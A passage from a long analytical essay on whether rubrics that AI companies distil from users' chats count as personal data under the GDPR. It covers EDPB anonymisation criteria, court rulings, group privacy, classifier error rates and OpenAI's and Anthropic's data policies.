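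This shows that a model can copy private text into instructions that it should have kept general. Hong and colleagues gave the case as an illustration and did not measure how often such copying happens. They used a small model from 2023, and the method was meant to sort short texts, not to describe a group's preferences.

The method splits the examples into many separate subsets and has the model propose the next word of the instruction from each one. It counts the proposals as votes and uses differential privacy to select a word with wide support. Adding noise to a sentence is difficult, so the method adds it to the vote counts instead. A phrase from a single review is unlikely to be selected.

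With ε = 8, the protected instructions were nearly as accurate as the unprotected ones. The film review result is weak evidence of this, because the basic instruction worked just as well without any examples. Sorting questions into six types was a better test, and accuracy there was 52% with the basic instruction, 69% with the protected one and 71% with the unprotected one. But this voting method would also tend to remove a concern that only a few users share, so a rubric pipeline that used it might never produce Dana's rule.

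*When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested persona skills, which are written profiles that tell an AI agent how to behave like a particular person. Models wrote the profiles from the simulated chats of 50 fictional users. A judge model found that the profiles retained 55% to 66% of the personal traits the researchers had given each user. Profiles written by GPT-5.4 kept about 90% of the communication-style traits but less than 20% of the demographic ones.

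Rewriting the users' messages to remove personal details and habits of speech helped only partly. For GPT-5.4, it lowered the overall share to about 50%, and most personality traits remained. Persona skills are meant to capture an individual, so they should reveal more than a group rubric. The difference would shrink as the group got smaller, and Mondal and colleagues have suggested trying their method on groups of one.

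The most encouraging results come from *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns the work of many users and AI agents into shared written lessons. The system separates each session into private and reusable material, and a language model writes lessons from each part without seeing the other. Lessons from the private material can go only into that user's own memory.

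The researchers planted personal facts, such as a half-completed loan application, in the files of synthetic users. Agents opened these files in 11% to 26% of their attempts at a task. When the researchers searched the memories that other users could read, they found a planted fact in at most 0.02% of checks. Users' preferences appeared in those memories more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. The purpose of a rubric pipeline is to share preferences, so the second figure would not by itself count as a failure there.

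The system can share a lesson with one user or with everyone, and Wang and colleagues leave sharing within groups to future work. The facts they planted were also unrelated to the tasks, so an agent could fix a spreadsheet without remembering the loan application beside it. In Dana's chat, however, the elder's threat explains why the advice about her family was wrong. A model that treated all her personal details as private might lose the reason for the rule, but if it kept the reason, it might keep enough detail for the elder to recognise her.

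## When a rubric is still personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company could keep an anonymous rubric indefinitely and sell it to other companies, and Dana would have no right to see it or have it erased. She would keep those rights if the rubric still counted as personal data. Removing her name is not always enough to make a rubric anonymous, because that also depends on who holds it and what else they know or could find out.

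### Who could identify Dana

Information is personal data if it relates to a living person and someone could identify that person. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) explain both conditions. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. For example, a car's service record relates to a mechanic if the garage is likely to use it to judge the mechanic's productivity.

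Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. This doesn't require their names. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. In Dana's community, many people may have a younger brother and several may have quarrelled with the elder, but perhaps only one has a brother who secretly passes her letters.

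The law counts only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. For a rubric to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Illegal methods usually don't count unless there is evidence that people would use them. The EDPB gives less weight to a contract that forbids identification, because the parties can change or ignore it. It also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, as they did for the interviews with scientists.

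The people who might identify someone can include friends, neighbours, rogue employees, journalists and criminals, depending on who could get hold of the data. The elder would be one of them if the company published its rubric. If the company kept it under tight security, it could argue that he was very unlikely to see it. But the EDPB warns companies not to assume that nobody would want to identify people, because motives are hard to assess and can change.

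### The Court's ruling in EDPS v SRB

The same text may identify Dana to one reader and not to another. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on such text in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced each commenter's name with a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the board could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that the board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte.

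The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the courts interpret the same way as the GDPR. The Court first held that the comments related to their authors, because opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them. Dana's remark that her family is the problem is also an opinion, so it would relate to her even in a file without her name.

The Court rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that coded data is always personal data if someone has the key. The comments were personal data for the board, which had the key, but they could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote them by cross-checking other information.

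This did not excuse the board from telling people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court held that the duty to inform people about recipients depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify those people at the time of collection, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

The EDPB had supported the Supervisor, warning that organisations might take data outside the law just by coding it before passing it on. The Court replied that the data counts as personal again if it goes to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying the people in it. It did not decide whether Deloitte had such means, and it sent the remaining issues back to the EU's General Court. The parties then withdrew the case, as LaCasse reported in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*.

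The European Commission has proposed writing a "relative" definition of personal data into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the Commission sees this as codifying recent case law, while the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly urged member states to reject it. The member states decided to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

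### A company with the logs and a deployer with the rubric

Suppose the company supplies its chatbot to a counselling service, with the rubric included in its prompt. The service decides for itself how to use the chatbot and never sees the logs used to create the rubric.

The company's file explaining users' reactions is personal data when the company holds it, even without names, because the company can trace each entry to an account or search its logs for the events described. The finished rule is probably not personal data, because an instruction not to assume that family is a source of support does not describe Dana, even if the company can look up the chats behind it. But a stored list of the accounts whose chats supported the rule would be personal data.

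The Court linked opinions closely to their authors when it was considering individual comments. A lawyer for Dana could reply that the rule expresses her opinion too, but a rule based on several hundred chats does not express any one person's view the way an individual comment does.

The rule would also be anonymous for the counselling service, unless the service had another way to connect it to someone. If the rubric included an example about a brother and secret letters, and one of the counsellors knew Dana, the example would be personal data for the service and, indirectly, for the company that supplied it.

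If the service only processes data on the company's instructions, however, the EDPB judges identifiability from the company's position, so that a company can't avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work. If the company shared its coded explanations with an independent partner, it would need to have told Dana about this kind of recipient when it collected her chat, even if the partner couldn't identify her.

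### The draft anonymisation guidelines

The draft guidelines give organisations a practical way to test whether data is anonymous. They would replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, so the details could still change.

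The test has three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference:** the data does not support a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data being tested, and could not come from general knowledge. Someone who reads that green is a popular colour may infer that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor.

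Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to examine whether someone could be identified as a result.

The EDPB suggests a way to check whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data. Here, the company would use the same process to write one rubric from all the chats and another from all the chats except Dana's. If both rubrics support the same conclusion about Dana, the conclusion does not come from her chat. The company would need to run the process several times on each set, because a language model may write different rubrics from the same chats. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison, but also limits how much the results can differ.

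### Three rubric lines

The criteria give very different results for the following lines. In the second, imagine that the rubric names a real town.

| Rubric line | No record isolation | No linkage | No inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Give step-by-step guidance", for all novices | Passes, because it describes no individual | Passes, because there is nothing to match | Passes, because it reveals nothing about a particular novice |
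| "People leaving the congregation in this town fear its elder" | Fails if only one person is leaving | Fails if readers can find out who is leaving | Fails if readers can tell whom it describes |
| "This user does not want advice to rely on family", in Dana's profile | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The generic line is almost certainly anonymous, even for a company that keeps the logs. Dana's original rule about religious minorities is probably anonymous too, because it covers so many people and several hundred chats support it.

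The line about the congregation could expose people even if it describes more than one person. If everyone in the town knows that three people are leaving, a reader would have reason to believe that each of them fears the elder. In a similar example from the EDPB, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that every member of the team is critical, although the survey reported only totals.

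The same line is also personal data about the elder, because he is his congregation's only elder and so can be identified. The GDPR protects him as well as Dana, so he could ask the company what data it holds about him. The company would have to respond without exposing the people who complained about him.

The line in Dana's profile is clearly personal data, so the company does not need the criteria to classify it. Even "give step-by-step guidance" would be personal data in a user's profile, because it would describe that user as a novice. A group label that a system attaches to an account to fetch the right rubric is also personal data.

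This test is little help to the devout user if her chats were not used to write the rule. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds a pattern in old loans and concludes that a new applicant is unlikely to repay. The conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old loan data personal. Similarly, the chatbot's guess about the devout user's religion is personal data even if the rubric is anonymous. Her data protection rights cover the guess but do not give her control over the rule.

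A single identifying line can make a whole rubric count as personal data. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data, the EDPB would treat all of it as containing personal data unless the organisation handles the parts separately. The company would therefore need to rewrite or remove the line about the congregation before treating the rest as anonymous.

### The motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends that organisations consider whether a "motivated intruder" with no prior knowledge could identify someone from the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can search public sources, and can question people who may know more. The ICO does not assume that the intruder has specialist hacking skills or would commit burglary.

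A test that assumes someone wants to identify people doesn't rely on the hope that nobody would try. A company could add a second test for people like Dana's parents, in which the intruder already knows what a relative would know.

Anthropic used the EDPB's draft criteria and the motivated intruder test to set the privacy standard for the cluster summaries it released in August. It assumed the intruder could use the most capable AI models. A company could have outsiders test a rubric against the same standard.

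### Anonymising is processing too

The GDPR still applies when a company's analysis ends in an anonymous rubric, because the company has to read and analyse personal data to produce it. The EDPB says that anonymising personal data needs a legal basis and, if the data is sensitive, an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing it.

A company may normally anonymise data under the legal basis it already has, if doing so is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. That would not help much in Dana's case, because the company collected her message for a different purpose.

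Writing an anonymous rubric also does not anonymise the logs the company keeps. Deleting the logs as soon as the rubric is written would count in the company's favour under the legitimate interests test. The company should also tell users that it produces anonymous data from their chats, and should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if the data could still identify them.

An anonymous rubric becomes personal data if new information or technology makes identification likely, so the EDPB recommends periodic checks. A company could withdraw an internal rubric that failed a later check, but it could not recall copies of a published one.

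### What erasure and objection can reach

Under the GDPR, Dana can ask the company to erase her data if she withdraws the consent it relied on, if she successfully objects, or if it processed the data unlawfully. The request would normally cover her chat, the explanation of her annoyance and any religious label attached to her account. If the company had shared any of this data, it would also have to tell the recipients about the erasure unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

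She has a right to have her data erased. If the rule still identified her, the company would have to delete or rewrite it. The right does not extend to everything the company learned from her data, so it does not cover an anonymous rule, even one that would not exist without her.

Similarly, a late objection can keep her data out of the next version of the rubric, but it leaves an anonymous rule in place.

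Erasure is much harder if a company has trained a model on the rubric. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract the data or obtain it through prompts. A model trained on invented examples of Dana's rule would probably contain nothing about her. A model fine-tuned on her own messages, as in the GPA-FT method of Mondal and colleagues, might have memorised some of them. If it had, she would have a much stronger case for asking the company to retrain the model or otherwise remove her data.

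If the company keeps a list of the chats behind each line of the rubric, it can check whether deleting a chat should change the rubric, but the list is itself personal data. Without the list, the company holds less information about users but may be unable to remove their influence. It could keep the list for a short, announced period in which people could object, and then delete it.

### Models and rules built on unlawful processing

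Opinion 28/2024 also considers what happens when a developer has broken the law while building an AI model. It doesn't cover written rubrics, but similar reasoning could apply to them.

If the same company then uses a model that contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another organisation deploys the model, it should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it, including whether a court or authority has found a breach. A counselling service would therefore have reason to ask its supplier where the rules came from.

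If the model is truly anonymous, however, the EDPB says that the GDPR would not apply to its operation, so the earlier breach should not affect it. By analogy, a company that had unlawfully analysed Dana's chat might be able to keep using an anonymous rule based on the chat. This seems to reward the company for its breach, and Dana would take little comfort in the rule being anonymous.

Authorities can still act on the original breach by imposing fines or ordering the deletion of unlawfully processed data. The EDPB says they may order the deletion of a whole dataset, or even the model, if removing only part of the dataset is impossible and the order is proportionate. An authority would find it easier to justify deleting one line from a prompt than deleting a model that millions use.

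### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete what they made from improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used deception to collect Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any work derived from it, including algorithms.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos.

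A 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, is closer to Dana's. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch private videos and had used customers' videos to train algorithms without consent. Under the settlement, Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

These orders do not depend on whether the algorithm still contains anyone's personal data, so they could cover an anonymous rule that falls outside Dana's right to erasure under the GDPR. Whether an order covered a rubric would depend on its wording, because a rubric is not obviously a "model" or an "algorithm", but it would be a work derived from the data.

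However, Dana could not demand such an order herself. The FTC would have to bring a case and show that the company had broken the law, or settle with it. These three cases also involved much narrower systems than a general-purpose chatbot. If the FTC acted, the company could easily remove Dana's rule from a prompt, but it would probably fight an order to delete a model trained on the rule.

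## Harms to groups when no one is identified

Suppose nobody could use the company's rule about religious minorities to find Dana or anyone else. The devout user would still get a guarded answer when she asked about her parents. She would miss out on good advice because of what the company believes about people like her, even though it had never identified any of them.

An anonymous rubric can stereotype a group by treating a preference that some members hold as if they all held it. It can also expose a group. If the company published a finding that many young people in strict communities ask chatbots how to leave, community leaders might take phones away from all of them, including Dana's brother. A company can also govern a group badly by making rules for its members without understanding their lives or giving them a say. Philosophers and lawyers discuss these problems as matters of group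 privacy, meaning a group's interest in how others define, describe and act on it.

### What a group's privacy could mean

In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) distinguish between "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' privacy, and "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole. They compare the first to a set that is blue because all its members are blue, and the second to a set that is heavy although each member is light. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People* defends a right to group privacy in the second sense, comparing it to a nation's right to self-determination, which no citizen holds alone.

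*Group Privacy* contains conflicting views of what counts as a group, but its editors find four kinds of group interest across the chapters. Members may want others not to discriminate against them. They may want to keep up their own practices, such as teaching children in their own language. Some groups, such as a sect that meets in private, depend on secrecy. And people may object to being grouped at all, even if nothing bad follows.

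These interests can conflict in Dana's case. The devout user might prefer that the company had never put her in a group. Dana's community could claim an interest in secrecy, but that secrecy would also keep outsiders from learning how it treats people who leave. But Dana may need the company to notice that people in her position exist.

### Groups that exist only in a classifier

Members of a congregation or a trade union know that they are a group, and they usually have someone who can speak for them. People don't choose the ethnic group they are born into, but they generally know that they belong to it. Users whom a model groups by their behaviour may have nothing else in common and may never learn that the group exists. Taylor gives an offline example from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, where people became part of a group just by going out for the evening. A city project exposed people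 in nightlife areas to scents, lights and colours meant to change their behaviour.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the act of grouping comes before the group. On a bus, someone looking for children who need an adult with them will pick out different passengers from someone looking for pensioners who qualify for a discount. Whoever chooses which characteristic to look for creates the group for a purpose. If that purpose is disrespectful, the grouping may wrong people before anyone acts on it.

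Even a familiar label can describe a category that exists because it was convenient for a model to use. In Ireland, "religious minorities" could cover Quakers, Sikhs and Orthodox Jews. Each community sees itself as a group, but the three may share little except being outnumbered.

It is hard to give rights to groups that exist only in a classifier, because one person may belong to a thousand of them and their membership can change in a moment. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* (2023) doubts that such groups could make a claim of their own, and proposes that people instead assert everyone's shared interest in not being profiled this way. Infants cannot make claims either, yet they have rights, and a parent can speak for them. Often no one outside the company can speak for one of these groups, because only the company knows that it exists.

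### Why privacy protections allow conclusions about groups

Taylor writes that large datasets can hide individuals but not the groups they belong to. Differential privacy is the clearest example. It limits how much one person's data can change a result, so it does not prevent any conclusion about a group that doesn't depend on one person's data.

Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 users in a group dislike advice about relatives, and Dana is one of the 7,000. Without her, the figure would be 6,999 of 9,999. Both shares round to 70%, and they still would if noise changed the count by a few users.

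The designers intended this, since otherwise nobody could do medical research with private data. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance may become more expensive as a result, but this would have happened whether or not that smoker took part, so Dwork and Roth do not count it as a breach of the smoker's privacy.

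By the same reasoning, differential privacy does not protect the devout user, because the company could conclude that she has a 70% chance of disliking advice about relatives even if it had never used any of her chats. Mühlhoff (2022) introduces the term "predictive privacy" for what she loses. Someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting sensitive information about them, without their knowledge and against their will, from the data of many other people. Mühlhoff treats it as a collective good that data protection law should defend. The devout user could not defend it alone, because the prediction depends on what other people disclosed.

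The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen made a related argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Data protection law mostly deals with what she calls vertical relations, between a person and the company that collects their data. Horizontal relations connect that person with everyone else the company can learn about from the same data. Dana has a vertical relation with the chatbot company and a horizontal one with the devout user. Giving Dana more control over her data, or paying her for it, would not help the devout user, who is not a party to the bargain. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which data companies may collect and for what purposes. These institutions might sometimes choose to allow more collection, if it would benefit the people affected.

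Predictive policing has already had effects of this kind. *How to protect privacy in a datafied society* (2022) explains that police software combines past crime records with other data to forecast crime in a neighbourhood or social group. A forecast is difficult to trace back to any individual's data, but it still affects the people in that neighbourhood or group.

### When the classifier is wrong

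To follow a rule about a group, a chatbot has to guess who belongs to it. For example, a chatbot might have 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to religious minorities, and use a classifier that is right 90% of the time for both members and non-members.

| | Labelled as members | Not labelled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-members | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

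The classifier labels 180 people as members, and 90 of them are not. Non-members outnumber members nine to one, so a 10% error rate among non-members produces as many false labels as correct ones. The problem is worse for smaller groups. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were members, the classifier would correctly label nine people as members and wrongly label 99. In the original example, the company would have to cut the error rate among non-members to about 1% for 90% of its "member" labels to be right.

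Members who are labelled correctly may still get bad advice. Suppose 30 of the 100 members want the chatbot to be cautious about their families. If the classifier recognises all members equally well, the rule will apply to 27 of those 30, but also to 63 members who do not want the caution and to 90 people outside the group.

The same errors affect the rubric when the company writes it. Say that 70% of members and 20% of non-members dislike advice about relatives, a gap of 50 percentage points. Among the 180 labelled people, 63 members and 18 non-members dislike it, which is 45%. Among the other 820, the figure is 21%. The company would see a gap of about 24 points, less than half the true one. In general, if errors have nothing to do with the preference,

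observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of labelled people who are members and b is the share of unlabelled people who are non-members. Here a is 0.5 and b is about 0.99.

Random errors therefore hide real differences more than they create false ones. Errors that follow a pattern can be worse. People may mention their religion to a chatbot mainly when it is causing them trouble. Suppose 20 of the 100 members are leaving their communities and all of them say so, while only 20 of the 80 contented members ever mention their faith. A model reading the logs would find 40 members, half of them leaving, when the real share is one in five. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the other 60 members never mentioned their faith.

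### What the rubric experiments show about groups

Mondal and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect their rubrics, though only for programmers. They randomly shuffled the labels "novice" and "expert" and extracted the rubrics again. For most kinds of request, they found fewer differences between the groups, and fewer rubrics passed a model's validity check. The researchers see this as evidence that the original rubrics captured real differences, and it fits the arithmetic above. But the method apparently still produced some differences between randomly formed groups. A company that extracted only one set of rubrics could not tell which lines described such chance differences. Shuffling also doesn't test for systematic errors, such as overlooking contented believers.

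They also checked whether a rubric for one country would suit another. For Indian users' writing requests, a rubric learned from Indian users won 64.5% of comparisons against the unsteered model. The same rubric scored 42.0% for American users and 39.2% for Chinese users, but these scores seem to come from comparisons with each group's own rubric, because the paper's table gives the remaining 58.0% and 60.8% to the American and Chinese rubrics. They therefore don't show that the Indian rubric was worse than no rubric.

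The numbers are also unstable. In a similar test with 50 requests per group, the Indian rubric scored 51.3% for Chinese users, 12 points more than before. At that sample size, chance alone can move a result by about 14 points in either direction. Even so, the overall pattern suggests that a rubric suits the group it came from better than it suits other groups.

The transfer test does not show that the rubrics are accurate, because GPT-4o both wrote them and judged the answers. According to one line, Indian users expect explicit appreciation of their contributions more than Americans do. A stereotyped rubric could pass the test as easily as an accurate one, because it would match GPT-4o's idea of the country it describes and not its idea of any other.

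Even an accurate statement about a group's average would be wrong for many people in it. The researchers grouped users by location, so a Swedish tourist in Delhi would count as Indian. An Indian programmer who finds constant thanks irritating would not know why the chatbot kept thanking her.

### The case for inferring group norms

A company that refuses to infer group norms can still treat groups unequally. Its model's default answers may already suit experts and Americans best, as the rubric experiments suggested. Mondal and colleagues point out that most alignment methods rely on ratings by paid annotators, whose biases may differ from users' preferences, and that training on general preferences favours the majority. Suppose advice to turn to relatives is good for 95% of users and dangerous for 5%. A model trained to please most people will give that advice to everyone, endangering the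 same 5% each time.

Adapting a model to one group need not make it worse in general. On MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation and following instructions, the four models fine-tuned for particular groups scored between 8.21 and 8.33 out of 10, compared with 8.32 for the original. On Arena-Hard, a harder general test, all four did better than the original. The version for Chinese writers won 48% of comparisons and lost 38%. Arena-Hard does not test Chinese tastes in stories, so some of the apparent success with Chinese users may have come from better answers overall and not from a closer fit to the group.

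A model's default answers serve some groups worse than others, which gives a company good reason to find out whom they serve badly, but less reason to guess each user's group and answer accordingly. For advice about relatives, asking every user whether their family is supportive would make the guess unnecessary.

Asking users instead of guessing will not always work. Asking every user about their preferred style of storytelling would be tedious, and some people cannot easily put such preferences into words. For low-stakes matters, a company could instead let users choose a style and see what it involves. The case for asking is stronger when the category is more sensitive and the advice more serious.

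### Why Anthropic leaves out population-level inference

Anthropic's privacy standard for the cluster summaries it shares with outside researchers does not count "population-level inference about anonymous users" as a privacy harm. Patterns in large groups are what the researchers want to study, and removing them would seriously damage the data. Anthropic gives the example of learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs, which is true of millions of people and does not show that any particular person is among them. Such a pattern becomes a privacy harm only if the group is so narrow that membership exposes individuals. Anthropic says the people who design and approve studies should deal with other concerns about group privacy.

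It is sensible for a test of anonymity to allow general findings, since forbidding them would rule out most social research. But job hunting is an easy example, because few people think less of someone for wanting a new job. A finding that users from a certain religious minority often ask how to deceive their parents would also name no one, yet employers, officials or other chatbots might then treat everyone in that minority with suspicion. Members of a larger group are harder to identify, but a false generalisation about the group affects more people.

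Leaving these concerns to study design could work if someone applied a clear standard at that stage. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed each study in the pilot with outside researchers, but its account does not describe a test for harm to groups or any consultation with the groups concerned. The standard also does not cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool, where a company would be most likely to turn a finding into a rule.

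Anthropic warns researchers that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude is instructed to prefer descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. An anonymous summary could therefore still make a religious group look worse than it is, so a separate check on group descriptions would be useful. Human reviewers can catch some of these problems. For example, Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading summaries.

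### Regulating inferences directly

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the EU's highest court has interpreted data protection law mainly as control over the data that goes into an analysis, and that people have little say over the conclusions. They propose a new right that would cover high-risk inferences companies make about people. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or if it is a hard-to-verify prediction or opinion that a company uses for important decisions.

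Before drawing such inferences, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for them
- why they are relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable.

People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

In Dana's case, the company would have to explain why a request for a dessert without gelatine is an acceptable basis for guessing someone's religion, and why religion is relevant to advice about parents. It would also have to report how often its labels were wrong. A company that admitted half its labels were wrong would find it hard to call the practice reasonable. The right to challenge would be weaker, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want it to start a dialogue and would not oblige the company to change its conclusion.

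They also think the law should rely less on whether data identifies someone. They want better remedies against profiles that companies build from anonymous data or from other people's data and then apply to an identifiable person. That description fits the devout user well. But they do not propose rights over anonymous data that nobody has applied to the person complaining, so this right would not help Dana's brother if his community's leaders read a published finding and took everyone's phones.

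Loi and Christen (2019) accept that some groups have a right to keep confidential what members share among themselves. But they doubt that individuals or groups should have a right to stop others from inferring things about them, and they find such a right especially implausible for groups. It could have strange results. Smokers might use it to object to research on lung cancer, and a strict community might use it to object to research on why people leave. It seems better to restrict what companies do with inferences about groups than to give groups a general veto over them.

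Discrimination law already does this for some groups. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district. The company had not singled out any individual, and a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. People whom a chatbot wrongly classified as members of a minority might make a similar argument. However, that case concerned ethnic origin, and EU law on religious discrimination mainly covers employment. Irish law also covers services, so the devout user might have a claim there if the cautious answers put her at a real disadvantage. Discrimination law would be less useful to a group that existed only in a classifier, unless its members happened to share a protected characteristic.

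### Who may speak for a group

If the harm is collective, the group could have a say before the company acts. The simplest way is community review, in which group members read a proposed rule and the findings behind it. They might tell the company to drop the label "religious minorities", or explain that a sharp reply about relatives usually concerns one quarrel rather than family in general. But if the company chooses the reviewers and can ignore them, the review may do little more than make the rule look legitimate.

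Members of a group will not all agree about being classified. *Group Privacy* describes four people whom a news website has classed as male conservative sports fans. One is happy with the articles the site selects for him, and another does not care. A third objects because the label is wrong. The label is right for the fourth, but he objects because he does not want personalised news.

Indigenous peoples have developed a stronger model, the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the movement for open data, which made data easier to share but paid little attention to who had power over it. Under them, anonymity would not be enough. A company that wanted a rubric for discussing ancestors or sacred places with Māori users would need to show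 that Māori would benefit, and to give Māori institutions authority over how it used the data. The principles are not law in themselves, and they suit peoples who have their own institutions and a claim to govern themselves. Applying them to every religious community would be risky, because a leader like the elder in Dana's would gladly accept authority over what outsiders may learn.

A data trust gives people more choice about who represents them. Trustees manage data, or people's legal rights over it, and have a duty to act in the members' interests. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), proposed letting people choose between trusts with different aims. A trust for people who had left strict communities could let a company learn from its members' chats on condition that the company removed details about relatives and let the trustees approve the final rule.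 Devout believers could join another trust. But a trust can only withhold its own members' data. If a thousand chats are enough for a rubric, a company that disliked the conditions could get them from other users.

Representative bodies can act for people who are not their members. Under the GDPR, people can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for them, and EU countries may let such organisations act without being asked. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a federation of German consumer organisations could sue Meta without instructions from any user and without first naming someone whose rights Meta had infringed. Identifying a category of affected people could be enough. This helps when people, like the devout user, do not know that a company has classified them. But the organisation would still need to show a breach involving personal data. It could challenge the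 reading of the logs or the guess about a user's religion, but probably not an anonymous rule on its own.

All these remedies require someone with the authority to represent the group, and the obvious candidate may be the wrong one. Taylor and colleagues observe that legal systems encourage groups to form organisations with a leader or board, so that courts know who represents them. This favours groups with a hierarchy, such as Dana's community, where the elder is at the top. The same book warns that group rights can strengthen the majority against vulnerable members. It notes that feminists objected to treating the home as absolutely private because this left women unprotected from violence there. Its editors therefore want group privacy to supplement individual privacy, never to replace it.

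A single representative would not be enough for Dana's rule, because people who have left strict communities know when advice about relatives is dangerous, and current members can judge whether a rule insults them or misdescribes their families. Neither group should be able to silence the other. Anyone who rejects the label should be able to remove it from their own account, whatever any representative has agreed.

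A group that exists only in a classifier has no former members, elders or trustees to consult. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting data protection authorities investigate before processing begins, without waiting for a complaint. An authority or independent auditor could examine which labels a company uses, how often they are wrong, and which rules depend on them. It would need access to information that companies do not normally publish.

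## Safeguards at the AI companies

Dana can't inspect the systems that read her chats, so she has to rely on the company's promises and on what outsiders find out. AI companies make these promises in privacy policies and help pages. Outsiders have confirmed only a few, mainly through leaked documents, interviews with contractors and one privacy audit. No company is known to have published safeguards for the whole process of turning private chats into rules about groups.

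### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT are in several documents. The most relevant are *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026), the *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026), and a help page on consumer data that OpenAI updated at the start of December.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to let it train on users' chats unless they opted out, where it had previously required them to opt in. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Anthropic also began keeping data for five years if users allowed training, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*.

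Anthropic's privacy policy permits training on chats "unless you opt out", according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, another site that tracks companies' terms. In its list of policy changes, Anthropic writes that it may use chats if people choose to allow it, which sounds like an opt-in, but the clause better describes what happens to users who never open the settings.

The dates in the table are those of the policy, help page or company statement behind each entry.

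| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on chats from personal accounts | On unless the user opts out (March 2026) | On unless the user opts out (October 2025) |
| Chats from before an opt-out | The promise covers only new conversations (March 2026) | Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training (2025) |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions (August 2026) | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise a 30-day period (2025) |
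| Human review | Yes, by staff and contractors (December 2026) | Yes, after removing account identifiers (September 2026) |
| Business customers | No training by default (December 2026) | The 2025 change covers only consumer products (October 2025) |
| Published aggregation rules | Says it removes identifying information, but gives no minimum group size (August 2026) | Minimum numbers of users and conversations, without the figures (November 2025) |
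| Outside audit | None mentioned in the privacy policy (August 2026) | Imperial College London, for one public release (August 2026) |
| Inferring values or group norms as a purpose | Mentions only "user needs and preferences" (March 2026) | Names broader aims, such as research on how people use AI (undated) |

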